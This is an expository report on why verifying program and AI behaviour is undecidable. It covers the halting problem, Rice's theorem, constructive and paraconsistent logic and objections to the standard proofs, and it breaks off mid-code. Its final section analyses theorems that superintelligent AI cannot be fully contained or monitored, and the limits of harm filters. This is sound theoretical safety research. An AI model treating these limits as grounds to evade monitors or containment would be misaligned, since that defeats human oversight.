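# Undecidability limits on verifying AI behaviour, and whether they depend on logic

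## Programs, properties and the logics in question

A yes-or-no question is undecidable when no algorithm, however slow, answers it correctly in every case. The standard examples concern computer programs, such as whether a program will ever stop running. They date from the 1930s, when Alonzo Church and Alan Turing were investigating whether a mechanical procedure could settle any precise mathematical statement, as David Hilbert had hoped. Church and Turing independently proved that no such procedure exists.

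An AI system is also a program, so asking before release whether it will do damage is asking about a program's behaviour. Whether the results of the 1930s apply depends on the exact question and on the class of systems. The limits might also hold in one logic but not in another, because the basic proofs assume that a perfect checker exists and derive a contradiction, and logicians disagree about what a contradiction allows one to conclude.

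### Programs that may never answer

A program takes a finite text as input and follows its instructions. It either stops and leaves an output text or runs for ever and leaves none. It therefore computes a *partial function*, a rule that gives each input at most one output; the function is *total* if every input gets one. A language that can express every algorithm must contain some programs that never stop, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) explains. Suppose a programming language contains only programs that always stop, and list them as $p_1, p_2, p_3, \ldots$. The function $D(n) = p_n(n) + 1$ is total, and it can be computed by finding the $n$th program, running it on $n$ and adding one. But $D$ differs from every $p_n$ at the input $n$, so no program in the language computes it.

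Turing modelled a program as a machine with a finite number of internal states and a tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol. A table fixes, for each state and each symbol under the machine's head, which symbol to write, which way to move, and which state comes next. The tape and the number of steps are unlimited. These idealisations make negative results stronger, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* notes, since no physical computer, with its limited memory and time, can do what a Turing machine cannot. The Church-Turing thesis holds that these machines capture everything one would call an algorithm. It cannot be strictly proved, but the rival definitions of the period all turned out to cover the same functions, and no counterexample has been found so far.

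Because the table is finite, one can write it as a string of symbols, and so number all the machines $M_1, M_2, M_3, \ldots$ Turing then constructed a *universal* machine $U$, which takes a number $i$ and an input $w$ and does whatever machine $i$ would do with $w$, so $U(i,w) = M_i(w)$. Ordinary computers are universal in this sense, which is why one machine can run any software. One program can therefore be another program's input, which is the fact that matters for verification.

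In this report, a program is clean if no input makes its output contain a given forbidden word. Asking whether a program is clean is nearly the same as asking whether a given machine will ever print a given symbol, which Turing studied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the label PRINT? for Turing's question.

Even short programs can make this very hard to answer. One example is a program that ignores its input, searches for positive whole numbers with $a^n + b^n = c^n$ and $n > 2$, and outputs the forbidden word if it finds them. Such numbers would be a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem. For more than three centuries nobody knew whether any existed, so nobody could have said whether the program was clean. Andrew Wiles eventually proved the theorem, which shows that the program is clean.

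### Deciding, confirming and certifying

A question about a class of inputs is *decidable* when one algorithm stops with the right answer for every input in the class. It is *semi-decidable* when an algorithm stops on exactly the inputs whose answer is yes and runs for ever on the others. For example, "Does this program output the forbidden word on some input?" is semi-decidable. An algorithm can run the program for one step on the first input, then for two steps on each of the first two inputs, then for three steps on each of the first three, and so on, stopping if the word appears. Every input eventually gets as many steps as it needs, so the algorithm finds the word if any input produces it. If none does, the algorithm runs for ever.

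No procedure can confirm cleanness in the same way, by stopping on exactly the clean programs. Emil Post observed in 1944, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* recounts, that a question is decidable if both it and its negation are semi-decidable, because one can run the two procedures side by side and wait for one of them to stop. Running a program on every input will eventually reveal any misbehaviour, so a procedure that confirmed cleanness would complete a decision procedure for the forbidden word, and no such decision procedure exists.

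Cleanness is a *semantic* (or *extensional*) property, meaning that it depends only on the function a program computes. If two programs compute the same function, either both are clean or neither is. A *syntactic* property depends on the program's text, such as its length or whether it contains the forbidden word. Searching the text for the word is quick but doesn't establish whether the program is clean, since a program can assemble the word letter by letter or contain it in a branch that never runs.

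Some properties are neither. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Dantsin and Wolpert, 2024) contrasts two properties of networks that process a sequence step by step and feed their own results back in. Robustness against small changes of input is extensional, but running time is not, because it can differ between two networks that compute the same function. PRINT?, read literally, is like running time, because a machine may write a symbol on its tape and erase it before it stops. The distinction matters because Rice's theorem, the most general of the classic undecidability results, covers only semantic properties.

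Most undecidability proofs work by *reduction*, a computable translation of one problem into another such that a solver for the second would also solve the first. The halting problem (does a given program stop on a given input?) reduces to the forbidden-word question as follows. Given a program $M$ and an input $w$, one can write a new program that ignores its own input, runs $M$ on $w$, discards $M$'s output, and then outputs the forbidden word. If $M$ stops on $w$, the new program outputs the word on every input. If $M$ does not stop, the new program never outputs anything and is clean. Writing the new program doesn't require knowing whether $M$ stops. Anyone who could always tell clean programs from the rest could therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing showed nobody can do. The translation must go from the problem already known to be unsolvable to the new one, a direction that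 is easy to get backwards.

A *verifier* is an algorithm that takes a description of a system and reports whether the system has a stated property. It is *sound* if it never certifies a system that lacks the property, and *complete* if it certifies every system that has it. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that certifies everything is complete. If the property is never outputting a forbidden word, a more useful verifier might certify only programs that end by passing their output through a standard filter, which blanks the output if it contains the word. This verifier is sound but incomplete, because it rejects programs that never output the word but lack the filter. Undecidability rules out a verifier that always stops and is both sound and complete for all programs.

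### All systems, one system, and the bill

People who ask whether an AI system is verifiable may be asking different questions, and answering one often does not answer another.

Someone verifying AI systems may want one algorithm that checks every system in some class. Undecidability theorems address only whether such an algorithm exists. They are about infinite classes, and the answer can be different for a smaller class. Dantsin and Wolpert prove a negative result for recurrent networks in general, but say that it leaves room for algorithms that work on restricted classes, much as the older theorems have not stopped people from producing verified software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly remarks that compilers and model checkers can analyse most of the programs that programmers and students write, despite the halting problem.

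Or they may care about one given system. Whether one particular program is clean is trivially decidable. One algorithm always outputs "clean" and another always outputs "not clean". One of them is right about the program, so an algorithm with the right answer exists, though this argument doesn't show which one it is. The Fermat program was therefore never undecidable, although it was unsolved for a long time. For a single system one wants a proof, and whether a proof exists is a separate question from decidability.

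The worry may instead be how much computation a problem takes. Complexity theory measures this by the number of steps an algorithm needs in the worst case as its input grows. A problem counts as feasible, roughly, if that number grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length $n$, and these problems make up the class P. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a problem that takes $17n$ steps, which a modern computer can solve in under a minute for inputs of size a billion, with one that takes $2^n$ steps, which it could not solve within a lifetime for some inputs of size a hundred.

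Some versions of the forbidden-word question lie well outside P. In one version, the question is whether the program outputs the word within $n$ steps on some input of at most $n$ symbols. The limit $n$ is written as a row of $n$ strokes, so that the question itself is at least $n$ symbols long. There are exponentially many inputs to try, but anyone who finds one that produces the word can prove it by running the program on that input for $n$ steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* calls this kind of evidence a *certificate*, and NP is the class of problems whose yes-answers have short, quickly checkable certificates. Nobody knows a feasible algorithm for the hardest problems in NP, but nobody has proved that there is none.

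If the same limit is written in ordinary decimal digits, thirty digits stand for about $10^{30}$ steps, so both the certificate and the work of checking it can be exponentially long compared with the question as written. Problems of this kind make up NEXP, short for nondeterministic exponential time. At this level there is no longer any uncertainty, because it follows from the hierarchy theorems that the hardest problems in NEXP have no feasible algorithm. These theorems state that a large enough increase in allowed time always lets machines decide more problems. With no limit, the question becomes undecidable.

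These classifications describe the worst case, which can be rare. Deciding whether a logical formula has a satisfying assignment is one of the hardest problems in NP, yet modern solvers often handle formulas with millions of variables. They still fail on certain small formulas.

Real computers are finite, so nothing about them is truly undecidable. A computer with $m$ bits of memory in all, running without further input, has at most $2^m$ configurations. If it runs for more than $2^m$ steps, it has repeated a configuration and is in a loop. Running it for $2^m$ steps therefore shows whether it will ever print the word. But 300 bits already allow more configurations than there are atoms in the observable universe, so this check is infeasible in practice.

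### Classical, constructive and paraconsistent logic

Ordinary mathematics uses *classical* logic, and two of its principles are in dispute here. *Excluded middle* is the principle that for any statement A, either A or not A. *Explosion* is the rule that from A and not A, any statement B follows.

The argument above about two algorithms, one that always outputs "clean" and one that never does, relied on excluded middle. So does a famous proof, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics*, that there are irrational numbers $a$ and $b$ for which $a^b$ is rational. If $\sqrt{2}^{\sqrt{2}}$ is rational, let $a$ and $b$ both be $\sqrt{2}$. If it is irrational, let $a$ be $\sqrt{2}^{\sqrt{2}}$ and $b$ be $\sqrt{2}$, which makes $a^b$ equal to 2. One of the two pairs must work, but the proof does not establish which.

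*Constructive* logic, also called intuitionistic logic, does not include excluded middle as a general principle. To prove "A or B", one must show which holds, and to prove that something exists, one must say how to find it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics*, the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer came to this view because he believed that deriving a contradiction does not in general establish existence. Constructive mathematicians do not claim that some statement is neither true nor false. Bauer (2016) points out in *Five Stages* that this would be a contradiction for them too, because it asserts both not Q and not not Q. They also keep the principle of explosion. Many instances of excluded middle can still be proved, because when a question is decidable, running the algorithm shows which answer holds.

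*Paraconsistent* logics are those without explosion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* describes a spectrum of motives for them, from the weak view that contradictions are always mistakes whose damage the logic should limit, to the strong view that some contradictions are true. Dropping explosion as a rule is not enough, because C. I. Lewis derived it from rules that look harmless. Suppose A and not A. From A, "A or B" follows for any B. From "A or B" and not A, B follows. The usual remedy is to give up that last step, *disjunctive syllogism*. In Graham Priest's logic of paradox, LP, a statement can be true, false, or both. If A is both and B is only false, then "A or B" and "not A" are each at least true but B is not, so the inference fails. LP keeps excluded middle, unlike constructive logic, which gives it up and keeps explosion.

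Some paraconsistent logicians also drop *contraction*, the rule that lets a proof use one assumption more than once. In its simplest form, it leads from "if A, then if A then B" to "if A then B". Curry's paradox relies on this rule. Let C be the sentence "If this sentence is true, then everything is true", and grant that C is true exactly when its content holds. It follows that if C is true, then if C is true, everything is true. By contraction, if C is true, then everything is true. That conditional is C's content, so C is true, and therefore everything is true. The argument doesn't use negation, so blocking explosion doesn't stop it. Anyone who wants an unrestricted theory of truth or of sets, contradictions included, has to block the argument at another step, and usually does so by dropping contraction.

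### Refuting a statement and refuting its negation

In *Proof of negation and proof by contradiction* (2010), a post on his blog Mathematics and Computation, Andrej Bauer complains that mathematicians use "proof by contradiction" for two different things: proving *not A* by deriving an absurdity from A, and proving *A* by deriving an absurdity from not A. In constructive logic, "not A" means that A leads to absurdity, so refuting A proves not A. Refuting not A proves only *not not A*, and the general rule for getting from there to A is equivalent to excluded middle.

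The textbook proof that $\sqrt{2}$ is irrational is thus constructively valid, though it is often thought not to be. Suppose $\sqrt{2} = a/b$ in lowest terms. Then $a^2 = 2b^2$, so $a$ is even. Writing $a = 2c$ gives $2c^2 = b^2$, so $b$ is even too, which contradicts the assumption that the fraction was in lowest terms. Since "irrational" means "not rational", the proof only has to derive a contradiction from the assumption that $\sqrt{2}$ is rational.

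The difference matters in practice for the forbidden word. If assuming that a program outputs the word on some input leads to a contradiction, then the program is clean, both classically and constructively. If assuming that the program is clean leads to a contradiction, then classically some input must produce the word. Constructively, this conclusion needs an extra axiom, Markov's principle, because the argument gives neither the input nor the number of steps to wait. An undecidability theorem is itself a negative statement, that no algorithm decides a certain question, and the natural way to prove it is to assume that such an algorithm exists and derive a contradiction.

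## The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The undecidability of cleanness follows from the undecidability of the halting problem. The usual proof that no program decides halting shows that, for any candidate, we can write a short program about which the candidate is wrong.

### A program that does the opposite

Let `halts(p, x)` be a program that always stops and returns yes or no. Its author intends it to report whether program `p` stops on input `x`, but nothing below depends on how well it does this. Now write:

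```
twist(p):
    if halts(p, p) = yes:
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

Given the text of a program `p`, `twist` calls `halts` to check whether `p` would stop when run on its own text, and then does the opposite. We can run `twist` on its own text. If `halts(twist, twist)` returns yes, `twist` loops forever. If it returns no, `twist` stops at once. Either way, `halts` returned the wrong answer. So every halting checker that always returns an answer is wrong in at least one case, and no program decides halting.

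Textbooks usually put this as a contradiction. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives the standard wording, in which we suppose a perfect decider exists, build the contrary program $q$ from it, and observe that $q$ halts on $q$ exactly when it does not. The version above never assumes a perfect decider, and it yields the slightly stronger result that every candidate errs on infinitely many cases. If a candidate erred on only finitely many, adding a table of the right answers would turn it into a program that decides halting, which is impossible.

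The argument needs a decider that always answers. A program that runs `p` on `x` and returns yes if `p` stops is never wrong, and `twist` can't contradict it, because `twist` would wait forever for its answer. The argument also needs programs that can take program texts as input, including their own. Finally, it needs a step that reverses the answer, which here is the `if` that chooses between halting and running forever.

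These requirements do not include unlimited computing power. *Generalizations of Rice's Theorem, Applicable to Executable and Non-Executable Formalisms*, by Huizing, Kuiper and Verhoeff, describes a toy language with assignments, conditionals and a statement `div` that hangs the program, but no loops. No program in the toy language can decide which toy programs halt, because a conditional and `div` are enough to write `twist`. A program in an ordinary language can decide this easily. It replaces every `div` with an instruction that records "no", runs the result, which must stop because it has no loops, and reads the record. The diagonal argument therefore shows only that a language of this kind cannot contain its own halting decider. A stronger language can supply one for the toy language, but if the Church-Turing thesis is right, no stronger language exists to supply one for Pascal or Python.

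Turing's 1936 paper does not contain this proof, although people often credit him with it. Hamkins and Nenu point out that the word "halt" does not occur there. Turing's machines are supposed to print the digits of a number forever, and he called a machine *circular* if it prints only finitely many. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument about stopping in 1952, and Martin Davis named the halting problem in 1958. Strachey (1965), in a letter to *The Computer Journal*, recalled that Turing had once told him a proof in a railway carriage, but that he had promptly forgotten it. The short proof in Strachey's letter concludes that "the function T cannot exist", where T is the function that gives the right answer for every program. This conclusion is too strong, since the proof rules out only a program that computes T, and the difference matters for the objections below.

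### Rice's theorem

H. G. Rice proved in 1953 that almost every question about what programs compute is undecidable. Call a property *trivial* if every program has it or no program has it. Rice's theorem states that every nontrivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. Dantsin and Wolpert write it in terms of program numbers. Let $\varphi_e$ be the partial function that program number $e$ computes, and let a property be a set $P$ of program numbers. If $P$ is neither empty nor the set of all numbers, and if

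$$\varphi_m = \varphi_n \implies (m \in P \iff n \in P),$$

then no algorithm decides which numbers are in $P$.

The standard proof generalises the reduction from halting to the forbidden-word question. Let `silent` be a program that loops for ever on every input, and suppose it lacks the property $P$. (If it has $P$, work with the negation of $P$ instead, since a decider for one becomes a decider for the other by swapping its answers.) Because $P$ is nontrivial, some program `g` has it. Given a machine $T$ and an input $w$, write:

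```
N(x):
    run T on w and discard the result
    run g on x and output the result
```

If $T$ stops on $w$, then `N` computes the same function as `g`, so it has $P$. If $T$ never stops, `N` never outputs anything, so it computes the same function as `silent` and lacks $P$. Applying a decider for $P$ to `N` would therefore determine whether $T$ stops on $w$.

For example, let $P$ be the property of outputting the forbidden word on some input, and let `g` be the program that always outputs it. Let $T$ be a machine that goes through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Nobody has yet proved it, though Stoddart (2019), in *The Halting Paradox*, notes that checks to somewhat beyond $10^{18}$ have found no counterexample. The program `N` then outputs the forbidden word exactly when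 $T$ halts, which is exactly when the conjecture is false. A verifier that could tell clean programs from all others would settle Goldbach's conjecture by examining a few lines of code. `N` contains no copy of the verifier and does not refer to itself.

Another proof uses the diagonal trick to construct, for any verifier, a program that the verifier misclassifies. Kleene's recursion theorem implies that a program can obtain its own text. Huizing and colleagues explain that the program carries an encoded blueprint of itself and rebuilds the full listing from it. Let `V` be any verifier that always answers, and let `c` be a program that obtains its own text and passes it to `V`. If `V` certifies `c` as clean, `c` outputs the forbidden word, and if `V` rejects `c`, `c` outputs something harmless. `V` is therefore wrong about `c` in both cases.

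Rice's theorem holds for any general-purpose programming language. The exact condition, given by Dantsin and Wolpert, is that computable translations exist in both directions between the language's programs and Turing machines, each preserving the function computed. They prove the theorem for recurrent neural networks by supplying such translations. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) cautions that the theorem establishes which properties are undecidable across all programs, but does not establish undecidability for any particular function.

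### Questions outside the theorem

Trivial properties are decidable, because a program that always gives the same answer decides them. Whether a property is trivial depends on the class of programs. Without `div`, every program in the toy language halts, so halting is trivial there, and a program that always outputs "yes" decides it.

Syntactic properties escape as well. One can count a program's lines, or check that it ends with a particular filter, by reading it.

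Behaviour within a fixed number of steps is also decidable. Running a program for a thousand steps on a given input shows whether it outputs the forbidden word within that time. The question is decidable even for all inputs at once, because a Turing machine that starts at the beginning of its input can read at most a thousand symbols in a thousand steps. Only finitely many beginnings of inputs need checking, though there may be far too many to check in practice. Rice's theorem does not apply, because a slower program might compute the same function but output the word only after two thousand steps.

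But some questions outside Rice's theorem are also undecidable. One is Turing's question of whether a machine will ever write a given symbol, which Hamkins and Nenu prove undecidable directly. Suppose some program could decide whether any program ever prints 0. Let $q$ take a program $p$ and use this decider, working in symbols other than 0, to check whether $p$ would ever print 0 when run on its own text. If the answer is yes, $q$ stops without printing 0, and if it is no, $q$ prints 0. Run on its own text, $q$ then prints 0 exactly when it does not, which is a contradiction, so the decider cannot exist. Hamkins and Nenu also show that printing and halting are nearly the same question, because one can alter any program so that it prints a special symbol just before stopping, or so that it stops as soon as it prints one.

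Requiring programs to always stop does not help much either. Some questions become decidable, such as whether the output on input 0 contains the forbidden word, since one can run the program and check. *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (2015) determines exactly which properties are decidable and semi-decidable for one important class of programs that always stop, those in which the number of iterations of each loop is fixed before the loop starts. Cleanness is still undecidable for this class. Given $T$ and $w$, one can write a program that on input $n$ runs $T$ on $w$ for $n$ steps, outputs the forbidden word if $T$ has stopped by then, and outputs "fine" otherwise. This program stops on every input, and it is clean exactly when $T$ never stops on $w$.

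### Eventually, never and always

Undecidable properties differ in how much one can learn by running the program. A run can confirm that a program will eventually do X, such as output the forbidden word, but it cannot refute this. The reverse holds for a claim that a program will never do X, such as cleanness. An "eventually" claim has the form $\exists n\, R(n)$ and a "never" claim has the form $\forall n\, \neg R(n)$, where $R(n)$ is something one can check by running the program for $n$ steps.

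A claim that a program answers every request has the form $\forall x\, \exists n\, R(x,n)$: for every request $x$ there is a number of steps $n$ within which the answer arrives. Running the program cannot confirm this, because there are always more requests to try. It can't refute it either, because an answer that is late may still come. Two small programs show that no cleverer method does better. Let $M$ be any machine and $w$ any input:

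```
A(n):
    run M on w for n steps
    if M has stopped: loop forever
    else: answer "fine"

B(n):
    run M on w until it stops
    answer "fine"
```

`A` answers every request exactly when $M$ never stops on $w$, so a general procedure for confirming that programs answer every request would confirm that $M$ never stops. `B` answers every request exactly when $M$ does stop, so a general procedure for refuting the claim that a program answers every request would do the same. No procedure can confirm in general that a machine never stops, because by Post's observation halting would then be decidable.

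Hamkins and Nenu's example is a program that prints one more digit each time it finds another pair of twin primes, which are primes that differ by two. Whether it keeps printing for ever depends on whether there are infinitely many such pairs, which is an open question. They also point out that a program stuck in a repeating loop is easy to detect, because an observer can notice when it returns to an earlier configuration. The hard cases are programs that neither stop nor return to an earlier configuration, such as one that searches ever larger numbers for a pair that doesn't exist.

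Questions of the "answers every request" type are strictly harder than the halting problem. A black box that correctly determined whether any ordinary program halts would let us decide any "eventually" or "never" question, but not whether an arbitrary program answers every request.

Turing nevertheless used the harder question to prove an easier one undecidable. He showed that a program for deciding whether programs ever print 0 could be used to decide whether they print infinitely many 0s. Given a program $p$, one can write a program $q$ that uses the decider to check whether $p$ prints at least one 0, then at least two, and so on, and that prints a 0 only if one of the answers is no. Then $p$ prints infinitely many 0s exactly when $q$ prints none, which can be checked by applying the decider to $q$. This last step works because the decider is a program, which makes $q$ a program too. A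 program that consulted the black box would not be an ordinary program, so the black box would not apply to it.

### Which semantic properties one can confirm

The Rice-Shapiro theorem, a refinement of Rice's result from 1956, describes which semantic properties are semi-decidable. *The Rice-Shapiro theorem in Computable Topology* (2017) states it for sets of numbers that a program can list. For programs with inputs and outputs, a semantic property is semi-decidable exactly when some algorithm can list finite tables of inputs and outputs such that a program has the property if and only if its behaviour agrees with every entry of at least one listed table.

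"Outputs the forbidden word on some input" fits this description. Each table has a single entry, which pairs an input with an output containing the word. "Answers every request" does not fit, because no finite table covers every request.

One direction of the theorem is easy. Given such a list, a procedure can run the program on more and more inputs for more and more steps, and stop when the program's outputs so far include everything in some table. For the other direction, suppose some procedure confirms a property $P$, and let `f` be a program that has $P$. Two facts follow, because if either were false, we could confirm that a machine $M$ never stops on $w$.

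- Any program `g` that agrees with `f` wherever `f` gives an output also has $P$, even if `g` gives outputs on further inputs. Otherwise, write a program that on input $x$ runs `f` on $x$ and, alongside, runs $M$ on $w$ followed by `g` on $x$, and outputs whichever result arrives first. It computes the same function as `f` if $M$ never stops and the same function as `g` if $M$ stops, so it has $P$ exactly when $M$ never stops.
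- Some finite part of `f`'s behaviour is already enough for $P$. Otherwise, write a program that on input $n$ runs $M$ on $w$ for $n$ steps, then runs `f` on $n$ if $M$ is still going, and loops for ever if $M$ has stopped. It computes the same function as `f` if $M$ never stops, and only a finite part of that function if $M$ stops. Again it has $P$ exactly when $M$ never stops.

So a program has $P$ exactly when some finite part of its behaviour has $P$. We can list the finite tables that have $P$ by writing a program for each finite table, running the confirming procedure on all these programs in parallel, and adding a table whenever the procedure confirms its program.

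Every program's behaviour extends that of `silent`, which has no outputs. The theorem therefore implies that if `silent` has a semi-decidable semantic property, every program has it and the property is trivial. So if a program can satisfy a nontrivial semantic property by never producing output, no procedure can confirm that property for all the programs that have it and no others. Cleanness is one such property, and so is any other ban on bad outputs. Rice's theorem also follows. If a semantic property $P$ is decidable, then $P$ and its negation are both semi-decidable. Since `silent` has one of them, every program has that one, and $P$ is trivial.

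*A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* states that having a program's source code lets one semi-decide exactly the same properties of its function as having an oracle that supplies the function's outputs but no code. This applies only to procedures that must handle every program.

### The objection that the specification is inconsistent

Eric Hehner, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, accepts that nobody can write `halts`, but disputes the reason given in the proof. In *Epimenides, Gödel, Turing*, Hehner (2020) reduces the argument to a constant called `halts`, which should be true if the procedure `twist` terminates and false otherwise, and `twist` itself, which calls itself again if `halts` is true. Neither value of `halts` is correct. Choosing between two constants is not a difficult computation, so Hehner concludes that the specification of `halts` is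 inconsistent, like the sentence "This sentence is false". He extends this objection to Rice's theorem, using a procedure that prints B if it prints A and prints A if it does not.

Stoddart defends Hehner with three programs: `Skip`, which stops, `Loop`, which doesn't, and `S`, which loops if the halt test `H` returns true for `S` and otherwise stops. A correct `H` must return true for `Skip` and false for `Loop`. Stoddart finds no value it could return for `S`, and infers that the specification of `H` has no model, meaning nothing could satisfy it.

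But `S` is a program only once somebody has written `H`. If `H` returns true for `S`, then `S` loops, and the correct entry for `S` is false. If `H` returns false, then `S` stops, and the correct entry is true. If `H` never returns, then `S` never stops, and the correct entry is false. So for every version of `H`, the resulting `S` has definite behaviour and exactly one entry in the table of correct answers, but `H` never returns that entry.

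The set of halting programs is well defined for the same reason. Let $B(p,n)$ mean that program $p$ stops within $n$ steps, which we can check by running $p$ for $n$ steps. Then $p$ halts if and only if $\exists n\, B(p,n)$. Hehner gives this formula while discussing a computer-checked version of the proof. The formula does not refer to a decider, so it is not circular in the way a liar sentence is.

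A version of this reply is as old as the popular form of the proof. A blog post by egdaylight quotes H. G. ApSimon, who answered Strachey in 1965 that T exists by definition, since every program either terminates or does not. ApSimon argued that the contradiction shows only that either T doesn't exist or the contrary routine is not a program. On this view, T does exist, so the routine is not a program. But it would be a program if some program computed T, so no program computes T.

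Some of the disagreement is about words. Hehner (2014), in *Epimenides, Gödel, Turing*, says Turing should have concluded that it is inconsistent to ask for a program, in a given language, that identifies the halting programs of that language. The theorem asserts that no program can do this. Hehner goes further and conjectures that every consistent first-order specification is satisfied by a computable function. Over the natural numbers, the formula $\exists n\, B(p,n)$ is a counterexample, because it specifies exactly one yes-or-no function of $p$ and no program computes it.

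Hehner also applied the argument to specifications, without assuming that anything is computable, and reached the same contradiction. Huizing, Kuiper and Verhoeff (2010), in *Halting Still Standing*, reply that he tacitly assumes that his self-referential equation has a solution. Every program does something when run, even if it just runs forever, but an equation may have no solution. In their later paper, they conclude that the halting function for specifications has no name in the specification language, but that this doesn't make it ill-defined.

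Hehner has since changed his position. He now argues, on his web page *the Halting Problem*, that the inconsistency arises only when the decider is written in the language whose programs it judges. On this view, a Python program might decide halting for all Pascal programs, but its answers might change when it is translated into Pascal. The toy language shows that deciders can exist outside a language, but there the outside language was stronger. Pascal can run the Python decider through a correct interpreter and get the same answers, so `twist` can call the interpreter and the inconsistency returns. Hehner's examples of answers that change on translation depend on something besides the input, such as the language the program is written in. An interpreter can supply the same information that the original program had.

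The troublesome programs are hard to set aside, because a program can contain a disguised copy of the decider with different code. Whether some code computes the same function as the decider is a semantic property, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can find all the copies. This is a problem for proposals to exclude such programs. Hehner, in *Problems with the Halting Problem*, suggests that if the definition leaves out the decider's result on its own text, nobody can require it to handle programs that call it. Yuan (2026), in *Paradoxes Are Not Contradictions*, would exclude paradoxical programs and keep the decider. Stoddart sketches a test that detects when `S` is calling it and reports an error, but a disguised copy can omit this detection. Rarity doesn't make a behaviour decidable either. Yuan finds it odd that the argument should apply to something as rare as a crash that displays one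 very long key, but a program can search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and display the key if it finds one.

Armstrong (2015), in *Avoiding Contradictions in the Paradoxes, the Halting Problem, and Diagonalization*, reads "HALT if and only if not HALT" as an instruction that loops for ever, and gives such statements a third truth value, "recursive". If the program HALT loops for ever, it doesn't always answer, so it is not a decider. Whether a paraconsistent logic would let the contradiction stand is a separate question.

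Another proof, which Hamkins and Nenu obtain by adjusting Turing's original argument, doesn't use `twist`. They go through all programs in order and build a list, putting in place $n$ the next program that prints at least $n$ binary digits. Every program that prints digits for ever gets a place. Let $\beta$ be the sequence whose $n$th digit is the opposite of the $n$th digit printed by the program in place $n$. Then $\beta$ differs from the output of every program on the list, so no program prints it. But whether a program prints at least $n$ digits is a halting question, because we can alter the program to stop exactly when the $n$th digit appears. With a halting decider, a program could build the list and print $\beta$, so there is no halting decider. Stoddart accepts Turing's own, very similar sequence as a properly specified object that no program computes. He therefore has no reason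 to reject $\beta$, and so no reason to deny that a well-defined halting question is undecidable.

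## Whether a program will harm people

The reduction from the halting problem still works when harm to people replaces the forbidden word. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues made this substitution in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) and concluded that nobody can fully contain a superintelligence, meaning a machine far more intelligent than the most gifted humans. The theorem had already appeared in their 2016 preprint of the same title. The theorem is correct, but the conclusion about superintelligence needs a further premise about what such a machine would do with the programs it can run.

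### The harming theorem

Alfonseca and colleagues define `Harm(R, D)` as a function that returns true if running program $R$ on input $D$ would harm humans, and false otherwise. For a superintelligent machine, $D$ is the state of the world, and the machine acts on the world through its output. A second function, `Control(R, D)`, calls `Harm(R, D)` and lets $R$ run only if `Harm` returns false. Computing `Harm` is the *harming problem*, and computing both functions is the *containment problem*.

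The proof doesn't depend on any particular definition of harm. It needs a routine, `HarmHumans()`, that harms people and takes a finite time, and it needs a way to run any Turing machine $T$ in isolation from the outside world. Now write:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    HarmHumans()
```

The first line harms nobody, because $T$ is isolated. The program reaches the second line exactly when $T$ stops on $I$. So `Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I))` is true exactly when $T$ stops on $I$, and a program that computed `Harm` would decide the halting problem. Since no program can decide the halting problem, no program computes `Harm`.

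Alfonseca and colleagues also claim that any solution to the harming problem would have to simulate $R$ on $D$ in isolation, so that the check itself doesn't harm anyone. This doesn't follow, since reading a program can be enough to show that it only prints a greeting. The theorem holds without this claim, because the reduction rules out every algorithm, whether or not it simulates $R$.

The text of `HaltHarm` is fixed and only its input varies, so no algorithm can tell which inputs to this single two-line program lead to harm. This is stronger than the usual summary, that no algorithm can check every program.

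Harm of this kind is semi-decidable, like outputting the forbidden word, because an observer will see it if it happens. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, uses the same construction to show that other kinds of harm are harder to verify. Suppose a program must not leak a secret bit, so it must publish the same output whether the bit is 0 or 1. Watching one run for each value never confirms that the program is safe, because runs that have agreed so far may still diverge. It does not always confirm a leak either, because a run that has published less than the other may only be slower. Duties to act are also harder to certify than prohibitions. Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics includes such a duty, since it forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. Pérez-Acle compares this duty to the requirement that a program answer every request.

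### From predicting harm to preventing it

If `Control` must give its verdict before $R$ starts, the containment result follows, because the verdict gives the value of `Harm`. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment this way, as preventing a machine from acting when there is reason to predict harm and allowing it to act otherwise.

One can also let a program run and block the harmful step when it comes. This is easy for `HaltHarm`, because a monitor can let $T$ run for as long as it takes and intercept any call to `HarmHumans()` without anyone knowing in advance whether the call will come. The theorem therefore rules out a method that always predicts correctly whether a program will do harm, but it doesn't rule out intercepting the harm.

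Interception is difficult for a different reason, which is that the monitor must recognise the harmful step. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, count a program as dangerous if it computes the same function as a given dangerous program. By Rice's theorem, no filter can stop all of these programs and no others. A filter can still stop all of them, but it will also stop some harmless programs.

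The 2021 version of Alfonseca and colleagues' paper has a passage on approximate solutions that is not in the preprint. It concludes that, at best, we must accept "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when deciding whether a machine is harmful. The theorem implies that every checker that always answers is wrong about infinitely many pairs of program and input, but it doesn't establish an error rate, which in practice depends on the pairs people give the checker. The errors can all be false alarms, as they are for a checker that certifies only programs it can prove harmless. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on programs built to defeat the checker, and describes the obstruction as "adversarial rather than typical". This is weak evidence about AI systems, because they are not random programs.

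### Cohen's virus

Computer scientists had met the same limit in the 1980s, when they wanted to detect viruses. A virus, as Fred Cohen defined it, is a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. In *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), Cohen supposes that a procedure `detect` can tell from a program's text whether it is a virus, and writes a program that he calls `contradictory-virus`. Without its optional damage routine, it is:

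```
cv:
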